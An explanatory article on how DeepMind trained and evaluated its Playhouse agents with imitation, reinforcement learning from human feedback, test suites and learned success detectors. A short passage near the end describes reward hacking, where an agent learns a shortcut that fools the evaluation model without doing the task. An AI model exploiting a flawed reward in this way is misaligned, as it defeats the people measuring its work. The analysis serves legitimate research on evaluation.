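The agent started from the parameters of an imitation-trained agent and trained on several losses at once. Each training batch combined 96 windows from recordings of people with 96 from setter replay, all 50 observations long. Cloning and the contrastive loss used the human half, while reinforcement learning used the replay half.

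| Part of the loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, movement | 1 |
| Behavioural cloning, language | 5 |
| Contrastive loss | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, movement | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, language | 0.1 |
| Predicting the return | 1 |
| Penalty for drifting in when to speak | 0.001 |

The team did not report what happened when it removed each part, so their separate contributions are unknown. Their purposes are mostly clear, though.

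The team used V-trace, an algorithm from DeepMind's IMPALA training system, for reinforcement learning. Many computers, called actors, run the simulated houses and send windows of play to a central learner, which updates the network. By the time a window arrives, the learner's policy has changed slightly from the one that produced it. V-trace corrects for this by weighting each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the actor's policy, up to a limit. If an actor chose an action with probability 0.2 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.1, the action gets a weight of 0.5.

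An extra output of the agent's network predicts the return from each moment. The algorithm makes an action more probable if the outcome is better than predicted and less probable if it is worse. This guards against crediting an action for a rise in utility that would have happened anyway. The prediction also substitutes for the rewards after a window ends, which matters because a window covers only about 13 seconds.

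Continued cloning discourages strange behaviour that the reward model happens to score highly, because such behaviour would usually differ from what people did in the recordings, and the cloning loss would penalise the difference. It also helps preserve skills that seldom earn reward. The protection is weaker in situations that the recordings don't cover.

Without the contrastive loss, reinforcement learning could erode distinctions that make little difference to the reward, such as the names of rarely requested objects.

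The reinforcement learning weight is half the cloning weight for movement, but only a fiftieth for language. The losses have different scales, so these ratios don't measure influence exactly, but the agent's language clearly stays much closer to imitation than its movement does.

The team gave no reason for the low weight. They may have chosen it because movement and language share the same reward. If the agent types "yes" just as it puts the duck on the shelf, the word gets credit for the placement. Because the agent speaks rarely, a few such accidents could distort its speech considerably, and a low weight limits the damage. The low weight may also have limited how much the agent's answers could improve, which would help explain why reinforcement learning improved movement more.

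The last part of the loss penalises the agent for drifting from its starting policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Language models usually get this penalty on everything they write, but the team found that its agents needed it only for the decision about when to speak.

The decision whether to speak is unusually sensitive because the agent makes it at every observation, about 1,125 times in an episode. If its chance of speaking each time rose from 0.4% to 2%, it would go from about 4.5 messages per episode to about 22. Reinforcement learning could raise this chance if messages often earned reward, or push the agent towards silence if wrong answers were penalised too heavily. The team did not say which it had seen. Movement is probably more stable because the recordings contain many more examples of people moving than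 of people typing, so cloning alone was enough to keep it close to human behaviour.

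## How people evaluated the agents

A rising reward can't show whether people are satisfied, so the team also used several other measurements. These ranged from automatic scores that needed no human judgment to live sessions that took a lot of people's time. The automatic scores were much worse at predicting how well an agent would do with people.

### Predicting a person's next action

The easiest measurement to run uses recordings of human play that the agent has not trained on. The software gives the agent the images and text that the human solver received, and records the probability the agent assigns to what that person did next. The result is the behavioural cloning loss on those recordings, often reported as an average log probability. This measurement needs no new human work, so the team could track it throughout training.

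One problem is that the agent never acts during this test. It always sees what a competent person saw, so it never has to recover from a mistake of its own. The other problem is the equal weighting of moments. Suppose an instruction spans 146 observations, and only one of them decides which toy the solver picks up:

| | Probability of each routine action | Probability of the decisive action | Total loss |
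|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 76.4 |
| Agent B | 0.58 | 0.9 | 79.1 |

Agent A has the better loss, but agent B is nine times as likely to pick up the right toy.

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports that some design changes improved the log probabilities but made the agent worse. The loss is still useful for noticing when training has gone wrong.

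### Six scripted probe tasks

A scripted probe task has the agent act, and a program checks the result. The instruction follows a template and appears after a random delay of up to ten seconds in a newly generated room. The team typically ran 1,000 episodes per task. These are the rules and some of the scores from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*:

| Task | What the program counts as success | People | Best 2020 agent | Agent without vision |
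|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Coming within a metre of the target in 30 seconds | 84% | 69% | 17% |
| Lift | Raising the right kind of object above one metre | 93% | 79% | 0% |
| Position | Getting an X within a metre of a Y | 65% | 37% | 2% |
| Colour | Replying with an accepted colour word | 73% | 57% | 14% |
| Exist | Answering yes or no correctly | 80% | 72% | 56% |
| Count | Giving the right number, from zero to five | 85% | 28% | 28% |

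The last column shows how much an agent can score by guessing. The answer to about half of the Exist questions is "yes", so an agent that can't see the room still gets 56%. In the counting task, the most common answers are zero, one and two. The best agent did no better there than the one without vision, so its 28% isn't evidence that it could count what it saw.

The one-metre rule for Position is lenient, but other rules are stricter than a person would be. The Lift task ends with a score of zero as soon as the agent picks up a wrong object, even if the agent would have corrected its mistake. All three question tasks end with the agent's first message, so a sensible reply such as "Which chair?" counts as a failure.

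These tests take little effort to run once someone has done the work of writing them. In 2020 the team used the average score on these tests to choose between two training runs of each agent and to decide when to stop training. This was reasonable because the final comparison came from human judgments.

Training directly on the probe tasks makes them much less informative. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning with the six programs supplying the reward. The agent did well on the probe tasks but poorly when people judged how it handled a wider range of requests. The paper's explanation is that the agent could not generalise to that variety.

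### Rating recorded attempts

People can judge whether an agent did what it was asked even when nobody has written a program to check. In 2020 the team used setter replay with recordings that it had kept out of training. Raters marked each of the agent's attempts as a success or failure and noted when any success occurred. The team collected about 10,000 rated episodes per agent this way. This method was faster than live play because the computers could generate many attempts at once and raters could skip through the video.

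Raters originally drew a curve of the solver's progress, as in the robot-arm work by Cabi and colleagues. This took too long, and the curves were hard to keep consistent between raters and between task types. The team switched to a simple verdict, which raters gave by drawing a spike above a line if the solver succeeded.

To save more time, the software removed from each video everything before the instruction, everything more than five seconds after the solver's first message, and anything beyond 60 seconds. More than 95% of human episodes ended within these limits, but the cuts could put agents at a disadvantage. A slow agent might finish after 60 seconds, and an agent that corrected a wrong first answer still failed because only the first answer counted.

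To see how consistent raters were, the team collected several verdicts on some episodes and compared each verdict with the majority. For human players, 88% of the verdicts agreed with the majority in one role and 92% in the other. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which figure belongs to setters and which to solvers.)

These figures overstate how much the raters agreed, because each rater's own vote helps to determine the majority. If three raters voted by tossing coins, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and two of the three would agree the rest of the time. On average, 75% of their votes would match the majority.

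### Live play with a human setter

The team cared most about how agents performed in live interaction. In each five-minute episode, a person played the setter, gave an average of 3.5 instructions, and reported after each interaction whether the agent had succeeded. The team collected about 2,200 episodes per agent, or roughly 183 hours of play. If setters gave one verdict per instruction, that makes about 7,700 verdicts per agent. Assuming the verdicts are independent, chance would shift a 75% success rate by only about one percentage point either way.

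In 2020, separate raters, rather than the setter, judged four agents by watching 27,895 recordings afterwards. The resulting ranking of the agents matched the ranking from replayed setters, and the success rates were close.

From 2021, the setters themselves judged the agents. A setter knows which object they meant, while a rater may have to guess if the instruction is ambiguous. But a setter can't rewind, and may be looking elsewhere when the agent knocks something over.

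The setters were told to play much as they had with human partners and not to search for the agent's weaknesses. The success rate therefore reflects ordinary use by people who want the agent to succeed.

Live results are also hard to compare because setters adapt to their partner. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* found that they give weaker agents easier instructions, which makes the difference between agents look smaller. Here is a made-up example:

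| | Success on easy requests | Success on hard requests | Score with half easy requests | Score with 80% easy requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 90% | 70% | 80% | 86% |
| Weak agent | 70% | 30% | 50% | 62% |

If both agents get the same mix, with half the requests easy, the gap is 30 points. If setters simplify their requests only for the weak agent, that agent scores 62% and the strong agent 80%, so the gap shrinks to 18 points. Running more episodes wouldn't correct this. Setters' habits may also change over the months, so agents tested at different times may face different requests.

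### The Standardised Test Suite

The Standardised Test Suite (STS) removes this difference by putting every agent in the same situations. The original version has 160 of them, in 16 categories of ten, all taken from recorded interactions. One of the instructions is to touch a candle. The test works as follows:

1. The software restores the simulated house as it was in the recording.
2. It replays the episode up to the instruction. The agent receives the images and text during the replay, so its memory contains what happened earlier, such as where the candle was.
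3. At a set takeover point, after the setter has asked for the candle to be touched, the agent takes control of the solver. The setter does nothing more.
4. The agent continues from there, and the software records what it does. It repeats this ten times from the same starting point.
5. A rater watches each continuation and marks it as a success or failure.

The agent's score is the percentage of continuations that succeed. Ten continuations are useful because the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, so it may touch the candle in one and walk past it in the next.

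Each agent produces 1,600 continuations, but they aren't independent tests. If an agent can't recognise a candle, it may fail all ten attempts at a situation involving one for the same reason. If success rates varied between situations with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the overall score would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points as an estimate of how the agent would do in new situations of the same kind. Comparisons between agents are more precise because the agents face the same easy and hard situations.

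The fixed situations also make the results easier to interpret. Researchers can see which category an agent fails in and watch two agents attempt the same request. To compare agents this way in live play, they would have to find two episodes that happened to be similar.

The harder suite used for the reinforcement learning work has 162 situations, which the team selected at random from the episodes with challenging instructions. One instruction is to make a triangle from two square objects and a rectangular one. Some requests have no obvious correct outcome. One setter wrote "Eat two fruits which are in pantry room", but the agent has no action for eating, so a rater has to decide whether picking up the fruit is good enough.

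The choice of situations could exaggerate a new agent's lead over the imitation agent. The setters were looking for the weaknesses of agents trained by imitation, so the harder suite probably contains many requests that those agents handle badly. An agent that was equally good overall but with different weaknesses might score higher. The effect is probably smaller than if the team had picked only situations in which the imitation agent had failed.

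### How well the cheaper tests predict live results

To compare the tests, the team ranked the agents by each test and checked how closely that ranking matched the one from live play. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Test | Human work for each new agent | Rank correlation with live play |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of human actions | None | 0.46 |
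| Scripted probe tasks | None | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | Rating the continuations | 0.81 |

For a sense of scale, take five agents and use Spearman's rank correlation, a common version of the measure:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's places in the two rankings. If a test swaps the first and second agents, and also the third and fourth, four agents are each one place off and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. So even the suite can rank two similar agents in the wrong order, and researchers who rely on log probability will often choose the worse one.

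Live play is an imperfect standard for judging the suite. Its results vary partly by chance, so even a perfect test of ability wouldn't match them exactly, and 0.81 may understate how good the suite is. The figures also depend on which agents the team compared, because ranking an agent without vision below one that can see is much easier than ranking two good agents.

Evaluating an agent with the suite took less than a sixth of the human hours that live play did, and the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents a month. Most of the saving probably comes from raters watching only the relevant part of an episode, while a live setter has to explore the house, think of requests and wait for the agent. The team also trained models to replace the human raters, which would save more time.

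### What the suite can't test

The suite tests only what happens after one instruction. As in setter replay, nobody answers if the agent asks which candle to touch. In live play the same question might lead to success, so the suite may favour agents that guess over agents that ask.

Cooperative tasks are also hard to judge when the setter doesn't move. The harder suite includes the instruction "Hand me violet candle in living area". The agent can bring the candle over, but the setter won't reach for it, so the rater has to decide whether holding it nearby counts. The suite can't test long exchanges in which the setter changes their mind or corrects the agent.

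Scores on questions can be misleading too. In the suite, an agent without vision did passably on questions because, much as in the probe tasks, many of them have only a few likely answers. Someone who asks where a ball is has also usually seen one. Researchers who want to know whether an agent uses what it sees should compare it with an agent that can't see, or give more weight to requests that involve moving things.

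Finally, the suite depends on restoring the exact state of the house, which is hard with a real robot. DeepMind's later agents in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) also play commercial video games, where researchers can't necessarily restore a scene so precisely. Even in the Playhouse, a change to the simulated physics could make an old recording play out differently.

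### Mistakes by human players and raters

The team also had people attempt the suite's tasks. Average annotators succeeded in only about 73% of attempts, while experts came close to 100%, so nearly all the situations were possible to complete and impossible requests can't explain most of the annotators' failures.

The team examined 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. The player had made a mistake in 59 of them, and the rater was wrong in the other 41.

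If these proportions hold for all the annotators' failures, raters wrongly failed about 11% of all attempts (41% of the 27% they marked as failures). Counting those as successes would raise the human score from 73% to about 84%. The true score would be lower if raters also passed some attempts that should have failed.

The result roughly matches the team's other estimate of rater accuracy, the nearly 90% mentioned earlier. That figure is a balanced accuracy, the average of the raters' accuracy on successful attempts and their accuracy on failed ones. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading when most attempts succeed. In the 2020 recordings, for example, a rater who marked every human attempt to follow an instruction as successful would have been right 93% of the time but had a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

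Rater mistakes also make differences between agents look smaller. Suppose raters correctly judge 90% of successes and 90% of failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would then score 74%, and one that succeeds 70% of the time would score 66%. The ten-point gap becomes eight points. A perfect agent would score only 90%.

The experts' near-perfect score doesn't fit this model, because raters with a fixed error rate would have failed about a tenth of their attempts too. Perhaps the experts' successes were easier to recognise, or somebody judged them more carefully. If clumsy successes are harder to recognise than clean ones, rater errors would affect weak agents and ordinary players more than strong ones, and it would be wrong to apply the same correction to everyone.

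Human performance also depends heavily on the test. Raters passed more than 90% of human attempts in the 2020 recordings, and people appear to have done about as well in live play in 2021. In both settings, players had a partner who could respond, and the requests were chosen differently from those in the original suite. An agent that scored 80% on every test would be below the human level in live play but above it on the original suite.

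The reinforcement learning paper describes some of its agents' success rates as "above the average human player", including on a special tower-building suite. This compares them only with the average player on a particular test, and experts may still do much better. The 2020 players were contractors paid a fixed hourly rate, so they had little reason to do their best on every request. If later annotators worked under similar conditions, an agent could beat them partly by making fewer careless mistakes, even if an attentive person could do everything it can.

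## Measured gains over imitation alone

In live play, the agent trained with behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning (the BC+RL agent) succeeded in 89% of interactions with people. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares it mainly with a BC agent, which had the same basic design but was never trained against the reward model. The BC+RL agent did better in live play, on all six scripted probe tasks and in the Standardised Test Suite. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the human judgments, because the agent also had a lot of extra training in the simulator.

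### Live play

The paper describes the agent's 89% success rate as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, which implies that human solvers succeeded 95.7% or 96.7% of the time. The discrepancy is probably due to rounding, since a ratio of about 92.5% could round to either number. Human solvers therefore failed about 4% of the time and the agent 11%, nearly three times as often, so "93% of human performance" makes the agent sound closer to people than it was.

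The team published the BC agent's live result only as an unnumbered bar in a chart and described the difference as significant. The closest published figure is for MIA, the 2021 imitation agent, which succeeded in just over 70% of its interactions. If the 2022 BC agent had done no better, reinforcement learning would have removed about three fifths of the failures. The true reduction was probably smaller, because the BC agent had 71 million parameters, compared with MIA's 57 million, and larger imitation agents did better with people. However, setters tend to give weaker agents easier instructions, which would have raised the BC agent's success rate.

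The BC+RL agent also finished sooner, especially when it had to move or handle something. The team timed each interaction from the instruction until the setter judged the task complete, then plotted the percentage of interactions completed successfully within a given time. The BC+RL agent's curve is higher, but a higher success rate can raise the curve even if the agent is no faster. If two agents both completed half of their successes within 20 seconds, but one eventually succeeded 89% of the time and the other 72%, the first would have completed 44.5% of its interactions by then and the second 36%. Dividing each curve by its final height would remove this effect.

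Reinforcement learning probably still makes the agents faster. According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, players in the human recordings were idle for an average of 69% of the time, and cloning teaches an agent to reproduce their pauses. Reinforcement learning discourages unnecessary pauses because the discount factor gives more weight to an early rise in utility than to a late one.

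### Scripted tasks and difficult requests

On the Position task, which asks the agent to put one object next to another, further imitation would not have produced the same gain. The BC agent's success rate stopped rising after about 700,000 updates. Starting from a pretrained agent, the team continued training one agent with imitation alone and another with imitation plus reinforcement learning on replayed human instructions. The second reached roughly twice the success rate of the first.

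Neither agent received any reward from the program that scores this task. The reward model had learned from people's marks on many kinds of request, and training with it also improved performance on a templated instruction with a fixed definition of success. The paper does not give the two percentages, and a doubling from a low starting point could still leave the agent well short of human performance.

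The harder version of the Standardised Test Suite has 162 requests, including "Hit the vehicle with the animal" and "Bring me 2 water swimming objects". Raters judged the BC+RL agent significantly more successful on these than the BC agent. As in live play, the BC+RL agent also completed more of the requests within any given time.

Only about 40 of the 162 requests are questions, so the overall score mostly measures movement, which reinforcement learning improved more than it improved answers. A suite with equal numbers of questions and instructions would probably have shown a smaller overall gain.

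The 71-million-parameter BC+RL agent also beat a BC agent with 165 million parameters, both in the suite and on the probe tasks. Size matters because a live agent has to choose its actions in real time, and a larger network needs more computation for each choice. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the team's best agent at that point was too large to test in live play. Reinforcement learning improves an agent without making it slower to run, but training takes more resources because it needs a second network to provide the reward and many simulated houses to practise in.

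### An agent trained on hand-coded rewards

The agent rewarded by the six probe-task programs provides a test of whether any form of reinforcement learning would have improved performance, even if the reward didn't come from people. Like the main agent, it combined reinforcement learning with continued cloning, but it did well only on those six tasks and did poorly on the 162 difficult requests.

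The content of those requests helps explain the result. More than 30 are for a tower, a row, or a shape such as a triangle, and none of the six programs rewards building any of these. Many of the questions are about where something is, but the only answers the programs reward are colour words, numbers, and yes or no. Training on those programs gives an agent no incentive to improve at describing a location, and may even teach it to give a colour or a number instead.

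Training an agent with a reward that is accurate for a few tasks does not make it handle people's requests well. This is the most informative control in the paper because it shows that reinforcement learning in the simulator was not enough by itself.

But the control agent differed from the main agent in its instructions as well as its reward. It practised on templated instructions with hand-coded rewards, while the main agent practised on instructions that people had made up. Some of the main agent's advantage may therefore come from more varied practice rather than a better reward. The two effects are hard to separate because nobody could write scoring programs for all the human instructions. One benefit of the reward model is that it lets an agent practise on those instructions.

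### Four sizes of network

The team repeated the training of the BC agent, reward model and BC+RL agent with networks of 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. It varied the size by changing the depth of the image-processing network and the width of the transformer and the memory. It then tested the agents of each size on the suite and on two probe tasks, Position and Colour.

The BC+RL agent beat the BC agent at every network size, and its performance rose with each increase in size, with no sign of a limit at the largest. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than compensate for networks too small to imitate well, because an advantage of that kind should have disappeared as the networks grew.

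The experiment doesn't show whether larger agents learn better or larger reward models judge better, because their sizes increased together. Training a 71-million-parameter agent against reward models of all four sizes would separate the two effects. The team wondered whether performance would follow a mathematical law, as the loss of language models does. It reported a steady rise but did not fit a formula, and four sizes would provide little data for one.

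Earlier experiments with MIA gave more confusing results. Larger imitation agents did better than smaller ones in interactions with people, but their total loss on new recordings was almost the same.

### Two rounds of tower building

A reward model becomes less reliable as the agent's behaviour changes, so the team tested whether a second round of marks would improve the agent further. To keep the experiment manageable, they used only one type of request, building a tower.

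In the first round, people played 55,000 episodes with the BC agent. Each setter saw the prompt "Ask the agent to build a tower" and added details, such as which objects to use or where to build. Raters marked the episodes, and the team trained a reward model on the marks, then used that model to train a BC+RL agent. People played another 66,000 episodes with this agent. The team trained a second reward model on the marks from both sets of episodes and trained a second BC+RL agent.

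The paper shows the results in a chart, and DeepMind gives the numbers in its article for general readers. They come from a special test suite of tower-building requests:

| Solver | Episodes marked for tower training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BC agent | None | 28% |
| BC+RL agent, first round | 55,000 | 57% |
| BC+RL agent, second round | 121,000 | 72% |
| People | | 61% |

The first round added 29 percentage points and removed about 40% of the BC agent's failures. The second added only 15 points but removed nearly as large a share of the remaining failures, about 35%. Two rounds are too few to predict how a third would have gone.

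In both rounds, the reward model and the agent started from the parameters of the imitation-trained agent, so the second agent did not build on the first one's training. If the team trained both agents for about the same time, the second agent's additional success must have come from the better reward model.

The second agent's reward model needed new marks because the BC agent's recordings show relatively few mistakes near the end of a tower, such as knocking it over while adding the last piece. If the BC agent finishes only about three towers in ten, most of its recordings show it choosing the wrong objects or failing to stack them. The first BC+RL agent gets near the end much more often, so its episodes contain more of these late mistakes. The new marks can also correct bad habits that the first reward model mistakenly rewarded, because raters see those habits in the agent's behavior.

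But the second reward model was trained on more than twice as many marked episodes as the first, so some of the gain may reflect the larger amount of data. The team could have tested this by collecting the additional 66,000 episodes with the original BC agent, so that only the source of the behaviour differed. The team acknowledged that more research was needed on how performance depends on the amount of data and how best to alternate between training and interaction.

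The method also required a lot of data. Its 121,000 five-minute episodes amount to about 1.15 years of play, all for one type of request. That is a third as many episodes as people marked for the general reward model. Repeating the procedure for every prompt would be impractical, although a mixture of prompts might need less data for each if the skills overlap.

The second agent's 11-point lead over people is impressive, but average players are a modest standard. Agents based on MIA had already roughly matched them on the original test suite before the team published any results with human feedback.

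### Smaller gains on questions

The team found significantly larger gains for movement than for language. In the scaling experiment, for example, tasks such as Position benefited more than questions did. Answers still improved, since DeepMind's chart of live results shows the BC+RL agent between the BC agent and people on both instructions and questions.

The team also tried the repeated-feedback method on a question-answering task, "Name objects". The paper links these "preliminary experiments" to the weaker gains on questions, but the sentence describing them is incomplete and doesn't give the outcome. The most natural reading is that repeated feedback helped less than it had with towers, or perhaps not at all. Without a result for "Name objects", the tower experiment can't support the claim that repeated rounds improve agents in general.

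The low weight on reinforcement learning for language is one likely reason for the difference, and less accurate rewards for answers may be another. Movement also gives the agent more to practise. A solver that builds a tower has to find, grab, carry and place several objects, and the reward model can score each step. An answer is usually one or two words, so the reward model has far less to score. A low reward for a wrong answer also doesn't indicate whether the agent misread the question, looked at the wrong object or chose the wrong word.

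Guessing can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. An agent that knows the answer to 60% of yes/no questions and guesses the rest will be right 80% of the time. If it learns 80% of the answers, its score rises to 90%, so a 20-point improvement in knowledge appears as a 10-point gain. This may matter for the Exist probe task, where every question is yes/no. It explains much less in the test suite, which has only a handful of such questions.

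The team suggested borrowing ideas from chatbot research, which had already used human feedback to improve written answers. Those ideas might help the agents choose their words, but unlike chatbots, the agents also have to search a house before they reply.

### Marks, practice and the form of the reward model

The main comparison shows that human judgments, a reward model and reinforcement learning together work better than imitation alone. It doesn't show how much each part contributed, or whether the same human effort would have achieved more if used differently.

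The marked episodes contain more play than the recordings that the imitation agents copied, although the two collections may overlap. People also had to watch and mark the episodes. MIA's results improved with more recordings, so a fair test of the method's efficiency would have used the same number of hours to record new demonstrations for the BC agent. The plateau on the Position task doesn't rule out gains from new demonstrations, because it came from further training on the same recordings.

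The BC+RL agent's extra practice might have helped even without human judgments. In the earlier Playroom work, practice with a reward for resembling people made agents much more successful, and the 2022 BC agent had no such practice. Comparing the BC+RL agent with one trained in the Playhouse with the older reward would have shown how much the judgments added. They probably added a good deal, since the older reward also favoured copying people's mistakes, but nobody has measured how much.

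The team's preliminary comparison of the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model with one that predicted raters' clicks directly isolates the effect of the reward model's form. The clicks were useful with both models, but more so with the IBT model. The comparison did not include a model trained on preferences between whole episodes, the usual method elsewhere.

Later work on robots provides that missing comparison. Nie and colleagues took a reward model that had learned from the timing of successful attempts and continued its training with different kinds of feedback. One version learned from comparisons between moments of the same attempt, such as before and after the robot dropped a cup. Another learned which of two whole attempts was better. They then used each version to train simulated robots on four tasks, with the same starting policy and 1.2 million practice steps per task.

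Averaged over training, the robots succeeded 36.7% of the time with comparisons within an attempt and 19.4% with preferences between attempts. This is probably because a preference between whole attempts doesn't show when one of them went wrong, while the robot's reward depends on changes from one moment to the next. The result supports the central idea of the IBT model, but it doesn't validate the exact Playhouse formula, because Nie and colleagues used a different loss, used successful attempts to fix the scale of progress, and gave the robots a separate reward for completing the task.

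### Tests outside DeepMind

No other group appears to have repeated the Playhouse experiment. DeepMind did not release the code, recordings or simulated house, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* says even the test suite would be difficult to share because it relies on the company's internal systems. An outside group would have to build its own simulated house and collect years of play, which makes it hard to check details such as the effect of the loss weights or the accuracy of the reward model.

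Researchers have nevertheless taken up the idea. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits the team with introducing inter-temporal preferences and groups these preferences with reward sketching, the earlier method of drawing a progress curve. But results from later progress models are hard to compare. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* describes a growing field that still lacks a shared framework.

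The experiment with the most similar method comes from Microsoft Research and the University of Edinburgh. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a commercial video game. At the start of a match, players run to one of three launch pads. The human recordings contained all three choices, but the researchers wanted an agent that always chose a particular pad.

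The researchers first trained the agent on 300 selected examples, and it then reached one of the pads in 89% of attempts. Next, they trained a reward model on preferences between whole attempts and used reinforcement learning to make the agent choose the left pad, which worked consistently. With the right pad as the target, the same method reached a success rate of only about 40% after a day of practice.

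This happened because the agent hardly ever went to the right pad when it began on the right-hand side, so reinforcement learning had few successes to strengthen. Jelley and colleagues solved the problem by having the agent imitate its own best attempts, as scored by the reward model, before reinforcement learning. In the Playhouse tower experiment, the agent started with a 28% success rate, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. Reinforcement learning may help much less with requests that the BC agent almost never completes.

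The *Bleeding Edge* experiment also supports the decision to start the reward model from the agent's own parameters. A reward model that used the agent's internal representation of the game predicted more than 90% of held-out preferences after about 100 comparisons, and it beat one with random representations at every amount of data. However, a program generated all the preferences, and the task took only about ten seconds, so the data lacked the disagreements and oversights of the human raters who trained the Playhouse reward model.

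A competition in the building game Minecraft gave less encouraging results with real human feedback. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, describe how teams trained agents for four tasks without a programmed reward, such as making a waterfall. Judges compared videos of the agents in pairs, and the organisers turned their choices into ratings, much as in chess:

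| Entry | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Two expert human players | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| Winning team, which combined hand-written scripts with learned parts | 0.73 |
| Third-placed team, which gave rare but important actions more weight in cloning | 0.06 |
| Organisers' cloning agent | −0.32 |
| KAIROS, with a reward model trained on preferences | −0.36 |
| KABasalt, with a reward model trained on preferences | −0.38 |
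| Random actions | −1.35 |

Neither of the two agents with preference-based reward models beat plain cloning. This is weak evidence against the Playhouse method, because the rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on modest hardware. KABasalt's developers also spent much of their effort making incompatible software work together. Still, the result suggests that adding a reward model does not always improve a competent imitation agent when feedback and computing power are scarce.

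The third-placed entry kept cloning but reduced the problem of equal weighting, partly through hand-written rules about which actions signal a new stage of a task. In the Playhouse, cloning could use the marks instead of such rules, giving more weight to the moments just before a positive mark. Comparing the BC+RL agent with an agent trained this way, without reinforcement learning, would show how much the BC+RL agent gained from practising its own behaviour.

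## Models that judge whole episodes in place of human raters

For the tower-building experiment, people marked 121,000 episodes and then rated the finished agents. DeepMind tried to reduce this work with evaluation models, which predict from a whole attempt whether people would judge it a success. The first dates from 2020, before the team had a reward model trained on marks. By 2025, DeepMind was using Gemini to score the agent's practice in a game it had never played.

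### The 2020 evaluation model

The model in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* receives the setter's instruction and 32 images, spaced evenly from the instruction to the end of the episode. For a typical Playroom task, that is about one image a second. An image-processing network turns each image into a vector, and a transformer combines these vectors with the words. The output is *p*, the estimated probability of success. Training minimises

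$$L = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

where *y* is 1 if most raters judged the episode a success and 0 otherwise. With *p* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 for a real success and 2.30 for a failure. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign on the second term, and would train the model to pass failed attempts.)

The training episodes all came from people following instructions, and 93% of them were successes. To keep the model from labelling every episode a success, the team put equal numbers of successes and failures in each training batch. It also evaluated the model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures.

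Failures were scarce, so the team created more by pairing successful videos with instructions from other episodes. This improved the score used to choose between model versions by 3.4%.

| Judge | Episodes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation model | Human players | 82.2% |
| Evaluation model | Best 2020 agent | 62.5% |
| Additional human raters | Human players and agents | 90.2% |

The model did much worse on the agents' episodes, partly because success tended to come earlier in those videos. Recordings of people stopped soon after they succeeded, while the agents' episodes ran for a fixed time. A model trained on recordings of people could therefore learn to detect success only in the last few images. The team built another version that also predicted the moment of success, and it did almost as well overall and better on some agents.

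An early version for questions was weaker. It ranked the agents in nearly the right order but overestimated how often they succeeded, probably because people had given few wrong answers for it to learn from.

### Mistakes that cancel out in an average

The model estimated each agent's overall success rate much more accurately than it judged single episodes. Across the agents, its estimates had an R² of 0.923 with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and the trend line had a slope close to 1.

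Averages can be accurate because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Raters judged the best agent successful in 57% of its episodes. Suppose the model also arrived at 57%. To have a balanced accuracy of 62.5%, it must then have passed about 68% of the successes and 43% of the failures. In 100 episodes, that gives roughly:

| | Model passes | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 57 real successes | 39 | 18 |
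| 43 real failures | 18 | 25 |

The model is wrong about more than a third of the episodes, yet the total it passes is still 57.

The model doesn't judge every agent equally well. If it passed 68% of successes and 43% of failures for every agent, one that never succeeded would still score 43%. The slope close to 1 suggests that the model rejected nearly everything the weakest agents did. That is plausible because an agent that can't see fails in obvious ways, while a better agent's failures look more like successes.

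The wide range of agents, some of which succeeded less than 5% of the time, also helps explain the high R². If the success rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an R² of 0.923 would leave a typical error of about 5.5 points. The model could then reliably distinguish an agent that succeeds 37% of the time from one that succeeds 57% of the time, but it might rank two agents five points apart in the wrong order.

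Reinforcement learning uses the individual scores, so the errors do more harm. In the example, an ordinary attempt earns an average reward of 0.57. Suppose a shortcut, such as putting any nearby toy on the bed, never succeeds but the model passes it 80% of the time. The shortcut earns an average of 0.80, so training would teach the agent to use it. Ranking finished agents is safer because none of them has learned to exploit the model's mistakes. Some risk remains if researchers try hundreds of agents and keep the one with the highest score.

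The team nevertheless listed reward as a possible use for evaluation models, along with removing poor recordings from the training data and choosing training settings. For the 2022 agents, it used the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model, which scores each moment. Scoring each moment suited these agents because their horizon was too short for a judgment at the end of a typical task to have much influence on their first steps.

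Judging the whole episode also has advantages. A probability of 0.9 from an evaluation model means the same thing in every episode, whereas IBT utilities have no fixed scale. The model's input also includes the end of the attempt, so the model does not have to penalise an agent for clearing a shelf before building on it.

### Flamingo and unfamiliar instructions

The team later built a larger evaluation model for the Standardised Test Suite, in which agents continue recorded situations. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) compared this model with Flamingo, a DeepMind model already trained on a vast collection of images and text. They hoped this broader knowledge would help with instructions that did not appear in the rated episodes.

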